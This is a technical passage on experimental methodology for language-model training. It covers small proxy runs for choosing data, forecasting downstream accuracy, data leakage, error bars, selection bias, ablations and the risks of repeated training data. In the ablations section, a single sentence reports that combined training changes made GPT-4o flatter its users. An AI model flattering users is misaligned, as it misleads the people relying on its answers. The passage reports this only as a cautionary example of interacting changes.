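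A benchmark ranks datasets reliably when scores differ widely between datasets but little between repeated runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 465 models and 30 benchmarks, instead measured noise as the variation in a model's score from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio of the spread in models' scores to this noise was closely related to whether small-scale rankings held at larger sizes. Averaging scores over several checkpoints also improved the predictions.

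Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes and extrapolating them. None was better for choosing datasets than a single small run that used the same compute. A single run cannot predict whether two datasets' trends will cross, so its success suggests that crossings which change the final order are fairly uncommon. The measured trends often crossed, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise.

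### Forecasting accuracy, probability and loss

A small model can improve without becoming more accurate. If its probability for the right answer rises from 5% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, its accuracy on that question remains zero. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also ranked datasets by the probability that small models gave to the right answers. This raised the share of correct decisions on two programming benchmarks from about chance to 80%. It did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, and ranking by accuracy usually worked better for models close to the target size.

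Loss is another continuous measure, but a lower loss does not always mean better performance on downstream tasks, the tasks people want a model to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 such tasks from an earlier study in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). Only 18 of the tasks (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

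On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the ranking of two training datasets reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web pages. Results also depended on the details of the experiments, with scores on CommonsenseQA rising and falling in one set of experiments but following a simple curve in another. The 39% therefore describes one set of experiments and may not hold for the same tasks in others.

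Apple researchers defended forecasting in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). They skipped loss and predicted accuracy directly from training compute, C, using

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. If Q is 50% at some level of compute and 60% with ten times as much, the formula predicts 69% with a hundred times as much. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs and forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error on 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on school mathematics problems.

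This shows that accuracy can be predictable under controlled conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and left out runs that scored within five points of guessing. An error of 2 points is small enough for planning a training run, but two candidate datasets may differ by less than that. The formula also cannot forecast a decline, because with positive A and α the accuracy it predicts only rises with compute. The power laws that fitted non-monotone curves on tabular data badly have a similar limitation.

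Scores tied to a particular task may predict better than general loss. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models worked solutions and measured how well they predicted each next token. A model too small to solve a problem may still predict a sensible next step. The best score for choosing datasets was the share of tokens that were among the model's five most likely predictions, with common tokens weighted more heavily. Using this score, models with 4 million parameters ordered more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly, with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. But Patel and colleagues picked the score from 80 candidates after seeing the results on these datasets, so it may do worse on new ones.

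The same approach can forecast the rest of a training run. Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on web-text loss. They tested only one model, so the result does not show whether forecasts from small models hold for large ones.

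### How fixed training settings can mislead

The best training settings depend on the data, so comparing datasets at the same settings can be unfair. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a 125-million-parameter model to compare the filtered web dataset DCLM-Baseline with a more strictly deduplicated version. DCLM-Baseline gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

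They explain such reversals by looking at a single training step. With learning rate η, the step lowers the validation loss by about

ηg − ½η²h,

where g measures how well the step's direction suits the validation data, and h measures how much curvature works against it. Suppose g is 3 and h is 20 for dataset A, while g is 2 and h is 10 for dataset B.

| Learning rate | Fall in loss with A | Fall in loss with B |
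|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.188 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.188 |

At a fixed rate of 0.25, B ranks above A, although A is better when each dataset has its own best rate (0.15 for A and 0.20 for B). At a very low rate, the curvature term almost disappears and the ranking depends on g, which in this example correctly puts A first.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each one, as developers would in practice. They compared how small and large models ranked the datasets using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but at low rates it was above 0.92 for three kinds of small model. Developers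 who ranked datasets using small models trained at the standard rate, then tested only the top few at full size, could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

The single-step argument does not guarantee this result. If h were 30 for dataset A, A's largest possible fall in loss would be only 0.15, against 0.20 for B, but a very low learning rate would still favour A. Wang and colleagues prove that low rates preserve the right order for a simplified kind of network, provided it is wide enough. For real language models, the evidence is experimental and covers only models of up to a billion parameters, trained on each text once. A low learning rate helps to rank datasets but does not show how much a full-scale model would gain from the better one.

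DataDecide used the same settings for every dataset at a given size, so its 80% figure does not show how often small runs identify the best dataset when the settings are tuned for each one.

### Mixtures and repeated text

Developers often have to decide how to mix a small amount of good text with much more ordinary web text. Short test runs can mislead them by repeating the good text less often than the full run will. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) propose shrinking every source by the same factor as the training run. For example, a 16-billion-token run that takes 10% of its tokens from a 200-million-token source goes through that source eight times. A 1-billion-token test with the same mixture would use only half of the source. Cutting the source to 12.5 million tokens for the test restores the eight passes.

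Zhou and colleagues mixed Wikipedia articles with web pages to train a model with 1.17 billion parameters. An ordinary test with a sixteenth of the tokens gave a share of web text 85 percentage points away from the best one. Matching the number of repeats reduced the error to 10 points, but for a model with 30 million parameters, it increased the error from 25 points to 55. Extrapolating from two ordinary tests of different lengths reduced the larger model's error to 9 points, but used 19% of the full run's tokens.

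These tests used a model of the same size as the full run. Changing the size causes another problem, because larger models can need fewer repeats. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026), 80% of the training text came from a specialised collection of 100 million tokens and the rest from the web, so more passes through the collection also meant longer training. On mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters had a lower loss with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 and used half as many training tokens. The loss was lower with 8 passes in all 12 paired runs. Four passes were also worse than 8, so the best number was between 4 and 16.

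Wang and Kanamori also showed that small runs can help forecast this kind of rise and fall. They trained models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, measured how much worse each number of passes was than the best at each size, and extrapolated the trend to shortlist the three most promising numbers. For collections of medical and legal text, the shortlists included the best of seven options at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. Reusing the best number from the 80-million-parameter models would have raised the loss at 520 million by 0.85 on the medical text and 2.49 on the legal text. Testing only the shortlist at that size would have used about 66% less compute than testing all seven options, even counting the small runs. The results cover few collections, but a shortlist seems safer than a single forecast. On the mathematical and scientific text, for example, one simple formula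 fitted to the smallest models chose 4 passes for the largest model instead of 8.

When training data comes from many sources, developers can train small models on different mixtures and fit a formula to the results to predict the best mixture. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Olmo 3. For 24 topics, it recommends training small models on at least 75 different mixtures. Each model has 30 million parameters and trains on 3 billion tokens, so together the runs take about 7% of the compute needed to train a single model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Rankings of mixtures from models with at least 15 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.89 with those from billion-parameter models, compared with 0.73 for models with a million parameters.

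The mixture with the best predicted score was not the best in practice. This resembles over-optimisation against a reward model, since searching for the highest predicted score also favours mixtures whose scores the formula overestimates. Chen and colleagues got better results at a billion parameters by adding a penalty for mixtures far from the original proportions. They also limited how often the final mixture could repeat any source.

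Other formulas include model size or training length, so the predicted best mixture can change with scale. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) used small runs to calculate a mixture for a model with 700 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens. That mixture outperformed the one calculated for 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that mixtures chosen with such a formula beat the alternatives in models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token.

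### Effects that small runs miss

Small training runs are most useful when they already contain the cause of an effect and measure that effect precisely enough. They can usually identify the better of two clearly different datasets, and they can show the harm from repeating text if they repeat it as often as the full run will. They can miss a benefit that appears only above a certain model size.

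Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by mixing invented biographies with web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the training tokens. Its recall began to improve steadily only when the share exceeded 30%. At 20%, training 16 times as long did not help, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times. The threshold was lower for larger models, and once the share passed it, their recall rose quickly to above 60%.

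As with junk text, the cause is limited capacity, which training uses where it reduces the overall loss most. Suppose one more unit of capacity lowers the loss on biographies by 1, or the loss on web text by 10/M, where M is the capacity already used for web text. If biographies make up 10% of the tokens, a unit used for them lowers the overall loss by 0.1, and a unit used for web text lowers it by 9/M. Web text gives the larger benefit until M reaches 90, so a model with fewer than 90 units of capacity learns no biographies. If biographies make up 20% of the tokens, the threshold falls to 40 units.

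Gu and colleagues found the same sudden change in validation loss, so a continuous score does not solve this problem. But the threshold, the smallest share that a model could learn from, was predictable because it followed a power law in model size. A developer could therefore raise the share until small models begin to learn, then extrapolate the threshold to larger ones.

Small runs can also stop too early. A short test may favour filtered text, but Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text can overtake it after many more passes. Longer pre-training damaged OLMo-1B, but the damage appeared only after fine-tuning, so comparing base models could not have revealed it. Springer and colleagues' much smaller models showed the same pattern once fine-tuned, so a small experiment can detect some later problems if it includes the later stages of training.

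## Testing whether added effort helped: held-out data and ablations

A training run of any size shows that a change helped only if nothing else explains the better score. Six steps rule out most other explanations:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets before any preprocessing.
2. Fix the measure, and the smallest gain that would matter, before seeing any results.
3. Change one thing between the two versions and keep the rest the same.
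4. Train each version with several random seeds.
5. Score both versions on the same held-out examples and compare them example by example.
6. Use the test set once, at the end, on the version chosen with validation data.

### Leakage

Splitting the data first helps prevent leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how people collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. The relationship will not exist in new cases, so leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. Reviews in 17 fields had found it in 294 papers. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites a later count of 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals are lower bounds and do not show what share of all papers have the problem.

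Four of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of data leakage mix training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, using both to choose features, and leaving duplicate rows across the two sets. A fifth is using a feature that would not be available in practice, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The other three concern test sets that do not match the cases the claim is about, because they contain data older than the training data, include the same patients as the training set, or are a biased sample.

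Kapoor and Narayanan also checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars that came with complete code and data. Four contained leakage, the same four that reported a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Correcting the errors removed the advantage in three of the papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth.

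Preprocessing can leak test outcomes into a model's inputs. Suppose a letting agent wants to predict whether a flat will let within a week, which half of all flats do. The agent uses target encoding, which replaces each flat's street with the share of flats on that street that let within a week. Suppose also that each street has two flats and that the street makes no difference to how quickly they let. If the agent computes the shares from all the data, each test flat's own outcome makes up half of its street's share. Flats that let within a week get a value of 0.5 or 1, and the others get 0 or 0.5. Ranking the test flats by this value gives an AUC of 0.875, although the street is uninformative. With ten flats per street the AUC is 0.68, and with fifty it is 0.58.

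To avoid this, the agent should compute the shares from the training flats alone. When computing the share for a training flat, the agent should also leave out that flat's own outcome, or the model will learn to rely too much on the share.

Sharma (2026, *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*) added a meaningless categorical feature of this kind to eight datasets. Leaky target encoding raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.059 when each category had about two rows, and by 0.006 when each had fifty. These effects are smaller than in the example partly because the other features already predicted many of the outcomes well.

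Sharma compared five kinds of leakage across three types of model. Target encoding before the split added 2.4 points on average, choosing features before the split added 1.9, and copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set added 1.5. Scaling features or filling gaps with the median before the split made almost no difference. Roth got similar results on up to 2,047 datasets, where scaling had no effect and target encoding added 2.1 points. Scaling has little effect because it uses no outcomes, and a mean computed from two thousand rows hardly changes when the test rows are left out. Scaling before the split matters more when there is very little training data, as in the smallest samples that Yan and colleagues used for their learning curves.

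Choosing features before the split can inflate measured accuracy far more when there are many features, because some will match the outcomes in any small sample by chance. In a demonstration from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), accuracy was 93.3% with features chosen before the split and 51.7% with features chosen from the training data each time. The guide limits every step that learns from data, including imputation, rebalancing and the choice of a cut-off, to the training data. A fixed conversion, such as square feet to square metres, can come before the split.

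Running SMOTE before the split also causes leakage, because the training set can then contain artificial near-copies of test patients. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a study of births in which this inflated test accuracy.

### How large a difference chance can produce

A clean test set still gives only an estimate. If a model answers n questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

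√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of an accuracy score p on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.45 percentage points at 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions. If two models' scores are independent and each has this standard error, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, or 2.05 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula and those for comparing two models.

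When both models answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together because some questions are easier than others. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference between the scores. If these are a share d of the n questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n), as long as the difference is small. With 1,000 questions and d at 10%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point.

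| Comparison at about 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions | Standard error | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 2.05 points | 4.0 points |
| Same questions, models differ on 21% | 1.45 points | 2.8 points |
| Same questions, models differ on 10% | 1.00 point | 2.0 points |

Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, model A alone is right on 65 questions and model B alone is right on 35. A's 3-point lead is three standard errors in the paired comparison, but less than one and a half if the scores are treated as independent. Even with pairing, a 1-point difference would need about 3,800 questions to reach significance. Several measured effects of deduplicating web text were smaller than 1 point.

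Disagreement on 10% of questions is a favourable case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the standard error of the paired difference is usually about as large as a single model's standard error. At 70% accuracy, this corresponds to disagreement on 21% of questions. Two versions of the same model should disagree less often.

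Language models also answer the same question differently on different attempts. Wang found that this usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so averaging several answers per question considerably reduces the noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy must beat another by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

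The formulas assume that questions are independent, but many tests include several questions about the same text. Miller recalculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised it from 0.44 to 1.34, because a model that gets one question about a passage wrong is more likely to get others about that passage wrong.

When outcomes are rare, the number of positive cases matters more than the number of rows. One of the civil-war papers had a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Its model had an AUC of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95. The model's lead over simpler models was not significant.

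None of these errors include the variation between training runs. Suppose the scores of runs that differ only in their random seed have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Comparing one run of each version then adds a standard error of 0.8 × √2, or 1.1 points, however many questions the test has. Averaging five runs of each version reduces this to 0.5 points.

When another language model grades the answers, the result depends on which model is used and how its instructions are worded. Adding more questions does not remove this source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignore these choices were 53–70% too small in two applications. Using the same grader for both versions cancels part of this error, but not a grader's bias toward the style of one version.

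People with little data often use cross-validation, which divides the data into, for example, five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. They then treat the five scores as independent, although the five models share most of their training data. When Roth built 95% intervals this way, only 55% of them contained the AUC measured on a separate half of the data. That measurement also has error, and if it were as noisy as the cross-validated score, even a correct interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. The intervals are still clearly too narrow, but the 55% figure exaggerates the problem.

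### Choosing the best of many versions

Trying many versions and reporting the best score makes the result look too good. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 1,000 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. If the scores are independent, the highest will be on average 1.87 standard errors, or 2.7 percentage points, above the true accuracy. The average excess is 1.7 points with 5 versions and 3.6 with 100.

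The winner's apparent advantage is smaller if all the versions answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises every score. If each pair of versions disagrees on 10% of the questions, the winner looks about 1.3 points better than the others, even though it is no better. Scoring the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it removes the bias.

Roth measured the effect by choosing the best of ten model configurations on the test data. This gave an AUC 0.040 higher than choosing one at random. Part of that gain is real, since the configurations included three kinds of learner with different settings, and some must have been better than others. The gain also barely changed with the size of the dataset, whereas a gain from luck should shrink as the dataset grows.

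Choosing between random seeds tests the effect of selection more cleanly, because no seed is better in general. In one of Roth's experiments, reporting the best of 10 seeds raised a random forest's AUC by 0.016, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. In another experiment, the gain from 10 seeds was 0.045, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect nearly disappeared with 5,000 rows or more.

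A research community can overuse a test set in the same way. Roth cites a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Roth treats this as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores, but Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder, because models that did better on the old test set generally did better on the new one too.

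Picking a checkpoint also means choosing among many versions of a model, and noise between checkpoints can make it look as if more training sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) describe their entries to a competition in which artificial agents search a virtual landscape for a target. One part measured how well a network's internal activity predicted that of neurons in mice doing the same task. They concluded that performance on this part rose and fell with training and was best at around 200,000 steps.

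Their scores do not establish this. The best score, 0.1517, came from the longest run, at 1.14 million steps. Two checkpoints at almost exactly 200,000 steps scored 0.1507 and 0.1470, a gap about three quarters as large as the range across all the deep networks they list. Telling a real decline from chance would require repeated runs at each length.

### Ablations and interactions

Most ablations remove one component at a time from a finished system and record how much the score drops. This can misjudge how much each component contributes when components depend on each other. Pham and colleagues tested two additions to a small network for another part of the same contest, which measured how often agents found the target under normal and altered visual conditions. The additions were normalisation, which rescales the incoming images, and gating, which lets the network suppress some of the features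 it has extracted.

| | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Without gating | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| With gating | 91.8% | 95.4% |

Added alone, normalisation gained nothing and gating gained 0.2 points, but together they gained 3.8. The interaction is the effect of normalisation with gating minus its effect without:

(95.4 − 91.8) − (91.6 − 91.6) = 3.6 points.

Pham and colleagues describe the two effects as roughly additive, crediting normalisation with 3.8 points and gating with 0.2. By the same method, someone who added normalisation first would credit gating with the whole gain. The table supports neither account, because almost all of the gain came from using the two together.

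There are two reasons to treat the numbers with caution. The results with normalisation alone are identical to those with neither addition on both success rates that make up the score, so one row may be a copying error. Pham and colleagues also describe adding the gating to a trained network and then training for another 350,000 steps, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

Testing every combination soon takes too many runs. Five components have 32 combinations, which means 96 runs with three seeds each. A smaller design adds each component to the bare system and removes each one from the full system, which takes 12 versions, including the bare and full systems themselves. If a component matters much more in one test than in the other, it probably interacts with another component. Testing changes separately can still miss harmful interactions, as OpenAI found when changes that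 had each looked beneficial combined to make GPT-4o flatter its users.

### A baseline with the same fault

An ablation also depends on a sound baseline. In *Max-Window Scale Estimation for Near-Lossless HiF8 W8A8 Quantization-Aware Training*, Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2026) wanted to quantise a language model with a billion parameters by running it with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and computation than the usual 16-bit ones. To help the model adjust, they trained it further on FineWeb text with 8-bit numbers in many of its layers. Their baseline was the same model given the same training with 16-bit numbers throughout.

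| Learning rate | MMLU, 16-bit baseline | MMLU, 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 0.00001 | 43.4% | 43.2% |

At the higher learning rate, the models with and without quantisation both scored barely above chance on MMLU's four-option questions. The further training had erased most of what they had learned before. Because it had harmed both equally, comparing them could not reveal the damage, and quantisation seemed not to lower the score. Lowering the learning rate raised the baseline by 16.7 points.

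Training loss did not reveal the problem, since it stayed stable and nearly the same with and without quantisation. Scoring the original model as well, before any further training, would have revealed the problem at once and taken little effort. The baseline only isolates the effect of quantisation, so the original model's score is needed to judge whether the whole procedure was worth doing.

The comparison at the higher rate was also misleading about quantisation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version trailed the baseline by 1.1 points at the higher rate and by 0.1 at the lower one. A weak baseline can therefore hide the harm a component does on one test and exaggerate it on another.

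### When held-out loss rises and accuracy improves

A careful comparison can still mislead if it uses the wrong measure. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models on worked solutions with long written reasoning. They fixed training at 51,200 updates, one example each, and varied the number of different examples. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

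| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Training Olmo3-7B for 128 epochs on 400 examples beat training it for one epoch on 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 points, depending on the test. Yet the loss on 1,000 held-out solutions rose substantially with more epochs, so early stopping on that loss would have ended training long before accuracy peaked.

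The two measures can diverge because a problem has many correct solutions, while the loss depends on the exact words of one. Suppose a model first gives the next word of a held-out solution a probability of 30%, for a loss of 1.2. After more training, it assigns most of the probability to a different wording, and the original word's probability falls to 5%. The loss on that word rises to 3.0, although the model's own solution may be just as good. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition makes a model more confident in its own way of reasoning, but they regard the cause as an open question.

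Much of the gain came from models finishing their answers. After one epoch, models completed only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Unfinished answers cannot score, so the one-epoch models could have got at most about a quarter of the answers right. The advantage of repetition might shrink if another method taught the models to finish.

The comparison was otherwise fair to the larger datasets, because Kopiczko and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for one epoch on 51,200 examples throughout. The mathematics scores are less precise than they look, because each year's set has only 30 problems, each answered 16 times. At 35% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points if all 480 answers are independent, but 8.7 points if a model always gets a given problem right or always gets it wrong. Even so, the rise over the first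 eight epochs appeared in all three models and on all three tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

More repetition did not always help. Qwen3-4B did best after 8 epochs and lost more than half of its accuracy by 128. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend adding epochs until the model predicts nearly every token of its training examples correctly. The smaller model reached that point sooner. They also found less forgetting on MMLU with repetition than with more examples.

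### Fragility under further training

Those tests took place immediately after fine-tuning, but developers often train a model again. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) tested the effects of further training, using Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The reasoning training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed.

Sheikh compared three versions of a model, each trained on 4,480 of the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, counting repeats. The "drilled" version was trained about eight times on each of 579 solutions, one per problem. The "once-trained" version was trained on 4,480 different solutions, each to a different problem. These two versions differ in both repetition and the number of problems. To separate the two effects, Sheikh trained a third version on the same 579 problems as often as the drilled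 version, but with a new solution each time.

Sheikh then continued training each adapter on everyday instructions that had nothing to do with mathematics. One test was an ordinary epoch, and the other was a short stress test at three times the learning rate. Accuracy on 221 held-out problems, with the models made to reason before answering, was as follows:

| Version | Before further training | After one epoch | After the stress test |
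|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Same problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Different problems, used once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |

The drilled model looked as good as the others until the next stage of training, when it lost 9.6 points more than the once-trained model in one epoch (95% interval 6.9 to 12.4). The version trained on new solutions to the same problems lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the texts, not from using few problems. The results clearly met the criterion Sheikh had set in advance for this conclusion, a gap of at least 20 points in the stress tests.

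The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In repeats with other problems and training runs, the extra loss in the stress test ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. An interval based on the test problems of a single run would not have shown this variation.

Five updates of further reasoning training restored almost all of the drilled model's accuracy, so it had not lost the ability to reason. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new adapter prevented the loss of accuracy in the ordinary epoch, but under the stress test the drilled model still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained model. Mixing a few of the original solutions into the later training also helped.

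Sheikh's result limits the case for repetition but does not overturn it. The Qwen model already solved about 95% of the test problems when made to reason, so repetition had almost no room to raise its accuracy. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, repetition more than doubled accuracy. A model that gains 20 points and later loses 10 is still ahead, but the two figures come from different models, tests and training methods, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable estimate. Sheikh also cites a 2026 study in which more epochs of reasoning training sometimes gave better results at first but worse ones after reinforcement learning.

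Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition draws out a model's existing skills more than it teaches new ones. Sheikh's result is consistent with this, though it covers only a single artificial task. When Sheikh taught the 9-billion-parameter model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could hardly do before, the version trained repeatedly on the same examples reached 37.9%, while the version trained on each example once reached 66.3%.

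If a developer has few worked solutions, generating several different ones for each problem seems safer than repeating the same text, at least for skills the model already has. Where that is too expensive, a few passes over the same text are less risky than many. In Sheikh's main experiment, three passes lowered scores by at most about three points in the stress tests, and five passes lowered them by 9.5 points in the test on instructions. Neither study put models that had gained a lot from repetition through another stage of training, so it is unknown how much of the advantage would remain.
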